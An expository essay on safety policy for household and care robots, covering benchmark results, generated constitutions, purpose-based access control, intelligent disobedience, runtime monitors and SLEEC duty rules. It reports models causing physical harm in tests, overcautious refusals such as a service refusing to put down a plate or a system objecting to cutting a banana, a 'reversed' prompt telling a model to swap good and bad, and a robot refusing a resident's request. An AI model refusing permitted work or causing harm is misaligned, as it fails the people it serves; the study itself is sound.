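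*How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated images, video and sound instead of text. Each model saw someone hide an object and ask for privacy, then received a broad instruction from another person who didn't know about this. It had to select every appropriate action from a list of three, two of which were appropriate. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, selected exactly those two in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for random guessing. About 93% of its selections respected the request for privacy, so many of its errors came from leaving out a harmless action. Most of the other models did little better than chance at protecting the object.

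Models also found fewer of the sensitive items as the number of objects grew, although close-up views mostly fixed this. Even with close-ups, several models flagged more harmless things in crowded scenes. A robot that uses close-ups would probably find a diary on a messy desk, but it might also refuse to move harmless items such as homework.

Both tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, for which the closest evidence concerns physical harm. Zhu and colleagues tested six models on everyday tasks, such as putting "the item on the left" into water when the item is a phone. Their count of harm included near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. In simulation, Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 9.1% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11.2%. On a physical robot arm, Claude Opus 5.5 caused harm in three of 13 runs and Grok 4.7 in ten.

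With the leases and a written safety policy, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell to zero, and it completed slightly more tasks safely than before. On the physical arm, four of the five models caused no harm in 13 runs each. Thirteen runs are too few to rule out a harm rate as high as 20%, but the 276 simulated runs with GPT-6 Astra are better evidence. The checks added less than 2% to the average time.

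Zhu and colleagues also tested two commercial robot-control services. One caused no harm but succeeded safely in only 28% of runs, and it wouldn't put down a plate after being told about a peanut allergy. The other caused harm in 59% of runs and never succeeded safely. Replacing written defaults with a learned model therefore still leaves a choice between refusing too much and allowing too much, which is now made through the model's training and the threshold.

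### A proof about labels

A household could combine the two methods by letting a classifier, a program trained to sort things into categories, label each new object. Cedar would then apply the family's rules to the labels. The proof about alcohol would still hold, but it would show only that the robot delivers nothing *labelled* alcoholic while the mother is out. If the classifier labelled a bottle of cider as apple juice, the robot could deliver it without violating the property that was proved.

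The solver can't find this mistake because it assumes the labels are correct, so someone has to measure the classifier's errors. Suppose the family brings home 1,000 new objects, of which 20 are dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, so it flags 19 dangerous objects and 98 harmless ones. If the mother reviews everything it flags, she answers 117 questions instead of 1,000, but she is never asked about the one dangerous object it missed.

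She could allow the classifier to add restrictions but not remove them. It could label a bottle alcoholic without asking, but only a person could label something safe for the baby. If the classifier missed a hazard, the robot would then refuse or ask a question when somebody tried to send the object to the baby. Requiring a person's label for every delivery would bring back all 1,000 questions, so the family might require it only when the recipient is the baby or the dog.

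Categories also extend rules written for a particular object. The rule added earlier that lets the robot give the handgun only to the mother covers only that gun. It wouldn't apply if a colleague from the police station visited and left another gun in a coat. A rule about weapons would cover both, provided that the robot recognised the gun in the coat.

### Labels that expire

An object's category can also change, because whether it is hazardous depends on the person involved. The birthday jewellery in Robohub's account of the contest, for example, is dangerous to the baby but harmless to the daughter.

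Recording the facts that make an object dangerous is safer than listing the people it could harm. If the jewellery is labelled "small enough to swallow", a rule can forbid the robot to deliver it to anyone under three, and the restriction will end on the baby's third birthday without an edit. A list that names the baby will stay in force until somebody remembers to change it.

Objects can also become hazardous as a child grows. A baby who can't open a bottle of bleach may be able to a year later, so a label such as "safe in a closed bottle" should have a review date. Objects themselves can change faster than people do. A frying pan is dangerous for half an hour after cooking, and a bottle of lemonade needs a different label once someone adds vodka to it. A classifier that labels things only when they enter the house would miss both changes.

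### Rules generated from photographs and injuries

Google DeepMind has tried to avoid hand-written categories by having a model generate the safety rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, started with ordinary images of homes and offices. They used a model to propose a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator to edit the image to match. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. The researchers also generated scenarios from US hospital injury reports. The full dataset, ASIMOV, has about 2.9 million instructions, 1,140 of them with human labels.

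The rules were combined into "constitutions", plain-language lists that go into a model's prompt. To improve a rule, a model generated a situation in which the rule would give the wrong result, then amended the rule. For example, a ban on injuring people could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version allowed for minimising harm.

The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgment of an instruction agreed with people's. In the "reversed" test, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow any constitution it had.

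| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

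The constitution with the best average, 84.3%, is longer than many novels, so parents are unlikely to check it. In normal use it improved agreement by only about four percentage points, slightly less than the two-line rule did. The comparison with the model that had no constitution is also imperfect, because that model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. The generated rules helped much more in the reversed test, so they may be most useful as protection against a manipulated or badly behaved model.

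Plain-language rules can cover an object that nobody has listed, but the model may apply them oddly. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the first objection as a failure of common sense and the second as a moral question on which people disagree. They want people to review and edit a constitution before a robot uses it.

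A follow-up, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models could apply a stated rule to what they saw. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Models did much worse when they had to point to objects in a picture that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight, with violation rates from 38.6% to 75%.

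Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples to list every object in the picture and mark each one true or false against the rule before answering. The trained model broke the rules less often than any of the major models they had tested. This format would suit a household because a parent could correct a wrong mark and a policy engine could use the marks as labels.

Google DeepMind's newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests behaviour closer to what a robot needs when it encounters an unlabelled bottle. Parada reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) that it measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) that the company's latest robot-reasoning model follows safety instructions better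 than its predecessor and other frontier models.

Even if a model scores well on ASIMOV-Agentic, the family still has decisions to make. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic does not address what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A model can learn from injury reports that bleach is dangerous to a baby, but someone in the house has to tell the robot that the green notebook on the kitchen table is the daughter's diary.

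## Judging what a request is for

A robot can have a correct label for every object in the house and still have no information about why someone wants one. Suppose the daughter is in the kitchen with her boyfriend at six in the evening and says, "Bring me the kitchen knife." She may want to chop onions, or she may want to threaten him. The mother has labelled the knife as shared and listed her daughter as someone who can handle it. She has left the boyfriend off the list of people it could harm, because otherwise the couple could never cook together.

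The fetch policy, with the added permit for shared things, allows both deliveries. No change to the rules can separate them:

1. A policy's decision depends only on the facts it receives. If a(x) stands for the facts about request x, the decision is D(a(x)) for some fixed function D.
2. Both versions of the evening supply the same facts, so a(cooking) = a(threat).
3. Therefore D(a(cooking)) = D(a(threat)), and the robot either brings the knife in both cases or refuses in both.

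Like Cedar, a language model has no basis for telling the two cases apart if it receives the same words, images and history in both. If its answers vary at random, it may refuse one request and grant the other, but it is as likely to refuse the wrong one as the right one.

Giving the robot more facts helps only when the motive affects something it can observe. If the robot heard the couple shouting ten minutes earlier, the two requests no longer match, and a rule could refuse knives after an argument. But that rule would also refuse a knife to someone who wants to make dinner after an argument, and it would miss someone who plans a threat without raising her voice.

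### Asking people for their reasons

The simplest extra fact is the person's own explanation. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, proposed that everyone who requests data should state a purpose, as in "SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing". Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones, both taken from a tree that runs from general purposes to specific ones. The system grants access if

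stated purpose ∈ allowed↓ and stated purpose ∉ prohibited↕

The down arrow adds every more specific purpose below those listed, and the double arrow also adds the more general ones above. Suppose the mother allows the knife for "household use", which covers cooking, opening parcels and games, and then prohibits games. The robot will refuse a request for "household use" as well as one for a game, because household use includes games, so giving a vague purpose doesn't avoid the ban.

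If the daughter lies and says "cooking" in both versions of the evening, the facts match again and the robot brings the knife. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that relying on stated purposes "requires complete trust on the users". In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (2005), they added a check on whether the person's role entitles them to claim the purpose. For example, marketing staff may claim "service update" only if that is their assigned work, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. A household could accept "cooking" only from someone in the kitchen before nine, which would stop the boyfriend from using it to get a knife in the bedroom at midnight. But the daughter is entitled to say "cooking" at six o'clock, and the check doesn't test whether she means it. Kabir, Wang and Bertino's *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (2011)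 has the same limitation, because it verifies the purpose from attributes of the person and the context.

Stated purposes are still worth recording, because they are much better evidence for refusing than for permitting. Someone planning a threat has a reason to say "cooking", but a cook has no reason to announce a threat, except as a joke. A household could therefore add:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"deliver", resource)
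when { context has statedPurpose &&
       context.statedPurpose in Purpose::"harm" };
```

Another program would have to classify what people say by purpose, and it would sometimes take a joke seriously. The robot would then refuse to fetch a knife, and someone in the family would have to get it from the drawer.

### Purpose as part of a plan

In most purpose-aware policies, a purpose is only a label with no defined meaning. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) lists this among their most serious problems. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) had already proposed a definition, under which an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose.

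They model planning with a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward r for taking each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less. The reward measures how well an action serves the purpose in question. The value of taking action a in state s, and planning perfectly from then on, is

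```
Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)
V(s)    = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a
```

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An action can be for the purpose only if no other action has a higher Q and its own Q is above zero. The second condition excludes pointless actions that happen to cost nothing.

Suppose the mother's rule is that the robot brings the knife only for cooking. Let dinner be worth 10 and γ be 0.9. Asking for the knife takes one step and earns nothing by itself. Whole vegetables need a knife.

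| Situation | Value of asking for the knife | Best alternative | Could the request be for cooking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vegetables are whole | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Do nothing: 0 | Yes |
| The vegetables are already chopped | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Cook at once: 10 | No |
| Dinner is already cooked | 0 | Do nothing: 0 | No |

A request can be for a purpose even if the plan fails. If the daughter burns dinner one time in five, asking for the knife when the vegetables are whole is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Asking is still her best option, so the request is for cooking even on the nights when dinner burns.

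This method can catch some lies, such as a claim to be cooking when dinner is already on the table. But if there are whole onions on the counter, a daughter who wants to threaten her boyfriend will make the same request as one who wants to cook. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". Their example is a doctor who sends a patient's X-ray to his private practice when the referral would serve both treatment and profit.

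A rule such as "never for threats" is even harder to check. The method can clear someone only if the prohibited purpose could not explain their actions, and an intention to threaten someone could explain almost any request for a knife.

Tschantz and colleagues designed the method mainly for audits after the event, when the auditor has more actions to examine. If the daughter takes the knife to the living room and doesn't cut the onions, the record no longer fits a plan to cook. The robot has to decide before any of that happens, so it usually sees only the first step.

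To test their definition, the researchers surveyed people through Mechanical Turk about a hospital that may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for treatment. Each scenario described a case worker sharing a record and stated the sole goal of the worker's plan. The researchers analyzed results from 187 people after excluding 20 who had missed simple questions about the text.

| Goal of the plan | Treatment | Said the worker obeyed the policy | Said the worker didn't |
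|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% |
| Cut costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| Cut costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

The goal mattered far more than the result, so most people would probably read "only for cooking" as a rule about the daughter's plan, which the robot can't observe. The survey didn't test how well people infer a plan, because every scenario stated it. Tschantz and colleagues also warn that mentioning plans may have prompted people to think about them.

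The researchers admit that the model holds people to an unrealistically high standard, since nobody plans perfectly. Under the table above, the daughter would count as a liar if she wanted the knife because the chopped carrots were too big. The auditor also needs a model of everything the person could have done instead. In an example with only three patients, one audit took between 4 and 70 minutes on a laptop, though the program hadn't been optimised.

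### The bag that may hold cigarettes

A robot in a home has to respond while the person waits. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) works through such a case. Mohammed, a care-home resident with respiratory problems and depression, misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, so the robot offers him chewing gum that is nearby. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke.

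The approach, called intelligent disobedience, comes from the training of guide dogs, which learn to disobey unsafe commands. It has five steps:

1. Set the robot's constant objectives, here Mohammed's physical and mental health.
2. Identify what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. Infer how he means to do it, which the robot takes to be smoking.
4. Check whether that plan conflicts with the constant objectives.
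5. Resolve the conflict, by finding another way to meet the request or by refusing.

The fourth step shows that either answer could harm him, because smoking could worsen his breathing and a refusal could worsen his depression. Paster and colleagues have the robot decline, apologise and ask whether it can help in another way, perhaps with meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. A visitor who made the same request would get only a brief explanation that smoking isn't allowed.

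The third step is the weakest. The robot's model contains three ways to relax (gum, meditation and smoking), so turning down the gum makes smoking look likely. But Mohammed would also turn down gum if he wanted his phone, a possibility that Paster and colleagues raise themselves. Suppose cigarettes and the phone are equally likely at first, and he would insist on the bag 90% of the time if he wanted cigarettes and 80% of the time if he wanted the phone. After he insists, the probability that he wants cigarettes is

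(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

These numbers are invented, but they show how little his insistence may prove. The robot would probably learn more by asking him what he needs from the bag, although he could lie.

Paster and colleagues formalized the approach only by matching the five steps to Mohammed's case. They give no equations for inferring his goal or for weighing his breathing against his depression, and they leave designers to decide when the robot should disobey. They assume that Mohammed shares the robot's concern for his health, though they admit he might prefer to smoke. They ran no tests, but they propose a simulation with the objectives written by hand, then a video game in which one player is the resident and another is the robot, and then live role-play.

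### What guessing at motives costs

The robot needs Mohammed's diagnoses, his smoking history and a record of what he has just said to guess why he wants his bag. In the fetch household, it would have to listen to the couple's arguments to judge a request for a knife. The daughter would give up a lot of privacy for protection that fails whenever someone shows no sign of what they intend.

Harmful requests are also rare, so most of the people flagged would be innocent. Suppose one knife request in 10,000 comes before a threat, and a program detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 requests, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones, so about 99% of the flagged requests would be harmless.

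Some people would face more of these accusations than others. Paster and colleagues suggest that a robot should take particular care when a resident with a mental condition asks for a knife in the dining room. Staff might agree in an individual case, but as a general rule this can deny someone a knife at dinner because of a diagnosis. In the fetch household, the boyfriend would be the obvious suspect because he is the outsider. He could dispute a rule such as "No guest may have the knife" with the mother, but a refusal based on his suspected intentions would be harder to challenge because he can't easily prove that he had no bad ones.

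Explaining the refusal can do further harm. Paster and colleagues want the robot to give reasons, but point out that a reason may reveal something private about another resident. If the robot tells the boyfriend that it refused because the daughter sounded frightened on the phone, it discloses her call and may put her in more danger.

### Judging effects instead

A robot could avoid much of this by judging what a delivery is likely to cause, whatever the requester's reasons. It would refuse to carry boiling oil past the baby whether the cook was careless or malicious. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) tests a similar approach in simulation. The robot receives an imperfect estimate of a command's risk, then complies, refuses, asks a question or proposes something safer. Each question halves the noise in later estimates. Preventing the robot from complying when the estimated risk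 was high eliminated unsafe compliance, although the safety methods also tended to make robots overcautious. People who rated written examples found refusals most trustworthy when they came with an alternative, which supports that part of the advice about Mohammed.

This robot takes some account of people's inner lives, because the simulation also gives it measures of the person's mood and trust. Evidence of intent is also evidence about the likely effects of a request, since a knife is more likely to hurt someone if the person holding it wants to hurt him. But the robot can refuse to bring a knife into a shouting match because knives are dangerous there, without having to establish which person means harm.

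Recent benchmarks give some support to this approach. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) gave embodied agents openly hazardous instructions. Agents using Qwen and Grok models were more likely to plan self-harm and damage to the surroundings than those using GLM and GPT models. The instructions themselves were harmful, so guessing hidden motives better would not have prevented this. These models are more than a year old, but newer ones still had trouble working out what residents knew or believed in the LUDIUS tests, even though the residents weren't trying to deceive anyone.

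*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests disguised requests more directly. It has 91 hazardous household scenes, each with three instructions that hide the harm or give it an everyday reason. Another 12 scenes have instructions for the same kinds of actions with nothing at risk, so a robot can't do well by refusing everything. A program checks the state of the simulation to determine whether harm occurred. Because the danger is in the scene, a robot that predicts the effects correctly can pass without working out why anyone asked. No benchmark could reward a robot for telling the two knife requests apart, since it would have to present the same input twice and score different answers as correct.

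Judging a request by its effects doesn't solve the case of the daughter's threat if the kitchen looks calm. But refusing her would do little to protect the boyfriend, because she can open the knife drawer herself. The robot's decision matters more for the mother's gun if she keeps it locked away and only she and the robot can get it out. Under the fetch policy, the robot refuses to bring the gun to anyone but her, so it doesn't have to judge motives, but refusing could be wrong in an emergency.

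## Duties to act and justified exceptions

Suppose the grandmother falls in the bathroom while the rest of the family is out. She is unconscious and makes no request, so the decision point has nothing to evaluate, and a robot that stays on its charger breaks none of the fetch policy's five rules. Most people would want the robot to call for help. They might also want it to open the bathroom door and check on her, even if the family has a rule against entering while someone is inside.

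### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the robot

An enforcement point is a kind of monitor, a program that watches another system's steps and intervenes before one of them breaks a policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the system.

Such a monitor has information about what has happened so far and the step that is about to happen, but not about the future. It must therefore catch every bad run after a finite number of steps, and it can reject a run only if nothing that happens later could make the run acceptable. If P is the set of acceptable runs, every run σ must satisfy:

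σ ∉ P ⇒ there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run. Logicians call policies of this form safety properties, meaning that "nothing bad happens", whether or not anyone's physical safety is involved. Access control fits this form because the bad event is a forbidden operation. If the robot hands over a beer while the mother is out, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

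"If somebody falls, the robot eventually calls for help" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. However long the robot has waited, it could still call in the next minute, so there is never a moment when it has definitely broken the rule.

Forbidding everything except the call doesn't ensure that the grandmother gets help, because a robot that never moves satisfies every policy that a halting monitor can enforce. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing. *Event Systems and Access Control* considers treating an obligation as a ban on all other activity, but prefers to treat it as a liveness property.

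### What a deadline adds

A deadline makes the duty checkable:

```
always (fall → eventually call)          never definitely broken
always (fall → call within 2 minutes)    broken at 2:00 if no call
```

The second rule is a safety property, and anyone with an accurate log can tell whether the robot broke it. But halting the robot can't enforce the rule, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. Schneider notes that halting could enforce a limit counted in program steps instead of seconds, since a halted program takes no more steps, but such a limit wouldn't help the grandmother.

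In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block the login. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request". If three units pass without a delivery, the rule is not yet broken, so the monitor must accept the run so far. The next clock tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can observe that tick but can't prevent it.

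The monitor can enforce the call only if it can make the call itself. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". The monitor holds back the program's actions while letting the program continue as if they had been carried out, then releases them once the audit happens.

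This technique works for database changes that nobody outside can see yet. It doesn't work for handing someone a beer, because the robot can't pretend to hand it over and decide later whether to do so. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply. They also note that a monitor can't insert an action if it lacks something the action requires, such as a secret key.

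Engineers therefore have to decide which actions a robot's monitor can perform by itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which concerns European data-protection law, labels each event according to whether the enforcer can observe, suppress or cause it. For example, a company can make erasing personal data "causable" by giving the enforcer a command that erases it. In the grandmother's case, engineers could give the robot's monitor its own access to a phone, so that it can call even if the planner fails to.

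The monitor can wait to see whether the robot makes the call without intervention. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer that inserts a required event just in time if the system doesn't produce it. The latest safe moment to start is:

latest start = deadline − longest time the action can take

If a call takes up to 20 seconds to connect, the monitor must dial within 1 minute 40 seconds to meet a two-minute deadline. This calculation is much less reliable for duties such as reaching the grandmother, since a closed door or a pile of laundry could delay the robot indefinitely. The monitor can guarantee that it dials but not that anyone answers, so the family should also specify whom the robot calls next.

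### SLEEC rules

Calling for help may not be right if the grandmother has slipped, got up again and told the robot not to make a fuss. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they cover, handle such cases by combining a default duty with exceptions. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives their basic form as "when trigger then response". The trigger is an event, sometimes with conditions on what the robot measures. The response can have a deadline, and "unless" clauses can replace it with something else.

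*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) includes a rule for an assistive robot that detects a fall. If the person doesn't assent, the robot must not call emergency support for four minutes. The rule treats lack of assent as a sign that calling would override the person's wishes. This is risky, because someone who is unconscious doesn't assent either. If the robot records only whether she said yes, the exception will delay help for the person who needs it most. A household could use a different condition:

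```
when PersonFalls then CallForHelp within 2 minutes
  unless personDeclines then AskAgain within 4 minutes
```

Under this rule, silence leads to a call, and only a spoken refusal delays it.

Before the robot uses SLEEC rules, programs can check them for conflicts. In a "vacuous conflict", triggering one rule always leads to a violation of another. Suppose one rule requires the robot to enter the bathroom when someone falls there, and another forbids it to enter while anyone is inside. Anyone who falls there is inside, so the robot can't obey both rules when a fall happens.

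Several "unless" clauses in a row are ambiguous in English because the last one could be an exception to the default or to the exception before it. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) warns that treating "unless" as a simple logical connective causes inconsistencies and recommends writing the rule as "if, then, else". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives the rules a precise meaning in classical logic, so ordinary solvers can work out what the robot must do.

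### One rule from start to finish

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues use that logical reading in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, published in April 2026. Their nine rules are for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme in a rehabilitation centre. One rule applies when a patient isn't exercising during training time. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. Three "unless" clauses follow, and a later clause can apply only if all the earlier conditions are true:

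```
c0: the patient is not exercising
c1: the patient did too few repetitions
c2: the robot has already encouraged the patient
c3: the exercises have caused a physical problem

c0 ∧ ¬c1             → show the next exercise after 1 minute
c0 ∧ c1 ∧ ¬c2        → encourage the patient
c0 ∧ c1 ∧ c2 ∧ ¬c3   → ask on the screen what the patient wants
c0 ∧ c1 ∧ c2 ∧ c3    → suspend the session and alert the nurse
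```

Suppose a patient stops after six of ten repetitions. The robot encourages him to finish. If he still doesn't continue, it asks on its screen how he is and whether he would like a longer rest or some water. If he has hurt his knee, it tells him that the session is suspended, and it alerts the nurse.

Suppose the patient finishes all ten repetitions and hurts his knee on the last one. Because c1 is false, the robot shows him the next exercise. If he hurts it on the sixth and stops, the robot first encourages him to continue. A patient who has stopped with a physical problem can be in four situations, depending on c1 and c2, and this rule alerts the nurse in only one of them. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot responds proportionately and doesn't mistake low motivation for an injury. The patient's safety therefore depends on the robot's ordinary program, which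 has to recognise severe problems. A family using this pattern for falls would do better to check for an emergency first.

The mealtime rule has a similar problem. Its clause about dangerously low blood sugar applies only to a patient in REM sleep, so one who is awake and not ready to eat just gets a reminder, however low their blood sugar is. But the rule contains a useful pattern for duties the robot can't be sure of fulfilling. The robot must gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes or else alert a nurse.

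To review the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods. Their comments led to several changes, including a new rule about patients who complain of being tired. The academics disagreed about whether withholding data without the patient's consent protects autonomy or simply follows the law. All four worked in fields related to computer science, and nurses and patients might have been more likely to ask about the injured knee.

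The researchers then simulated 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the system selected the expected duty in every one. They worked out the expected duties from the system's own rules, so showing another exercise to the patient with the injured knee would count as correct. The result is good evidence that the software follows the rules, but the simulation didn't test whether the rules are good.

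The checks added 76.1 milliseconds on average and at most 104. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of that, and most of the rest was communication and other processing. In tests with artificial sets of up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. A family is unlikely to write enough rules for this to matter.

The researchers also tried the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, which carried out the correct duties. The prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so the trial didn't test them, although they are the part of a SLEEC rule that would matter most after a fall.

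### Permissions that create duties

Access-control languages can also express some duties. A usage-control policy could require the robot to tell the mother before it gives the daughter painkillers. A halting monitor can enforce this by withholding the painkillers until the robot has told the mother. If the policy lets the robot tell the mother afterwards, the monitor can't enforce the duty this way, because the daughter already has the tablets.

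*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) describes an access-control model that records each obligation as a subject, an action, the objects involved and a time frame. The duty to tell the mother would be something like "robot, report, painkiller delivery, within an hour". This makes it possible to check the log, but somebody still has to respond if the hour passes without a report.

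*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) adds dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. The system it describes controls software agents with a deontic language, which expresses permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. In one example, a payments agent may make a large payment if a treasury officer approves, and must then report it to the authorities within 15 days. A dispensation removes the duty to report if the customer is legally exempt. In the fetch household, the robot could have a duty to report each painkiller delivery to the mother, with a dispensation if she was in the room.

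The language also lets people state which of two particular rules takes priority, whereas in Cedar the prohibition always does. The decision engine is separate from the language model that runs the agent. In preliminary measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds.

When the engine permits an action that carries an obligation, it always registers the obligation. It can't ensure that the agent fulfils the obligation, but the system tracks the deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. Joshi and colleagues plan to use digitally signed receipts as proof that a duty is complete, which would be better evidence than the agent's own report. In the LUDIUS episode where the robot called Claire from too far away, there would have been no receipt from Claire.

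The table compares what these languages can state and check.

| Language | Duties it can state | What triggers them | What programs can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | None | Nothing | Permit and deny decisions, in advance |
| XACML | Instructions sent to the enforcement point with a decision | A request | Decisions, but the language doesn't track duties to completion |
| Usage control | Actions before or during an access | A request or continuing access | Whether the action has happened, before access starts or continues |
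| SLEEC rules | Duties with deadlines and ordered exceptions | An event or condition | Conflicts between duties, in advance |
| Joshi and colleagues' deontic language | Duties that follow a permitted action, and releases from them | A permitted action | Missed deadlines, but not conflicts in advance |

Only the SLEEC rules would clearly cover the grandmother's fall. The deontic prototype evaluates its policy when an agent tries to act or sends a message, and she falls without any agent doing either. A household could use SLEEC rules for duties and Cedar for permissions, but it would have to decide what happens when a duty requires something that Cedar forbids.

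### The daughter and the gun

In Tae Wan Kim's armed thief scenario, the hardest case of this kind from the 2021 contest, the question is whether the robot should make an exception and bring the daughter her mother's gun so that she can defend herself.

For the robot to bring the daughter the handgun during a break-in, the family would need to add a permit to the fetch policy and a break-in exception to every forbid rule that applied. Rule 1 doesn't permit the delivery because the gun isn't the daughter's. Rule 4 forbids it because the mother hasn't listed her daughter as able to handle the gun, and the rule added to protect the handgun forbids it as well. Rule 5 would also block it if the boyfriend were beside the daughter, and the hazard check probably would too.

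The family could then prove only that the robot gives the gun to nobody but the mother unless it detects a break-in. Access to the gun would depend on the program that detects break-ins. Someone who wanted the gun for another reason could break a window to trigger it, and a thief could force the daughter to ask for the gun. Even in a real break-in, the robot would have to carry the gun through a house with a thief in it, and the thief might reach the robot before the robot reached the daughter.

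The strongest argument for an exception is that refusing can also cause irreversible harm. If the daughter knows how to use the gun and the police are 20 minutes away, she could die because the robot refused. When the mother chooses a fixed ban, she should understand that she is accepting this risk to avoid others.

Joshi and colleagues' approach to overrides would let her decide at the time. The policy would name her as the only person who can approve the delivery, and the robot would deliver the gun only after receiving her approval through a secure channel. As a police officer, she can probably judge the situation better than the robot can. But she might not answer in time, and she would have to judge it from a distance.

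The robot could also call the police, alert the mother and tell the daughter where the noise is coming from, none of which requires an exception. If the alarm is false, the result is a wasted police visit and some embarrassment. The robot should carry out these duties immediately, whatever the family decides about the gun.

The robot could also judge for itself whether an unlisted exception is justified. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulate a care robot that reminds a resident to take medicine. He snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that he hasn't taken the medicine. A rule requires the robot to tell a care worker, but it could instead record the missed dose or remind him again, which would leave him more control.

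The robot may make an exception to a rule only if the most similar cases in its database support the alternative and the alternative's expected effects fit the robot's "character". The character is a group of settings for how much the robot values wellbeing and autonomy and how much risk it accepts. An elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience supplied the judgments in the database.

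A database of past cases suits medicine reminders, because similar cases come up often and a care worker can review the robot's choices several times a week. The database could also show which past cases led to a decision. It would be a poor guide to whether a robot should deliver a gun during a burglary, since few practitioners have experience of that situation. A search for the most similar cases can still return results even if none is a close match.

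### Override now, account later

Hospitals often handle emergencies with break-glass access, named after the glass people break to set off a fire alarm. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives on a ward where the nurse doesn't normally have access to his record. She selects an emergency override and gives a reason, and the system opens the record immediately. It also logs what she did so that someone can later check whether the override was justified.

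This reverses the usual order, in which the system establishes that access is justified before granting it. It works well for the nurse because a delay could kill the patient, while an unjustified look at his record usually does less damage. The hospital knows who she is, and she could lose her job if she was only curious. Her training also helps her judge whether the emergency is real. The hospital can't restore the patient's privacy after a misuse, but it can discipline the person responsible and tighten the rules.

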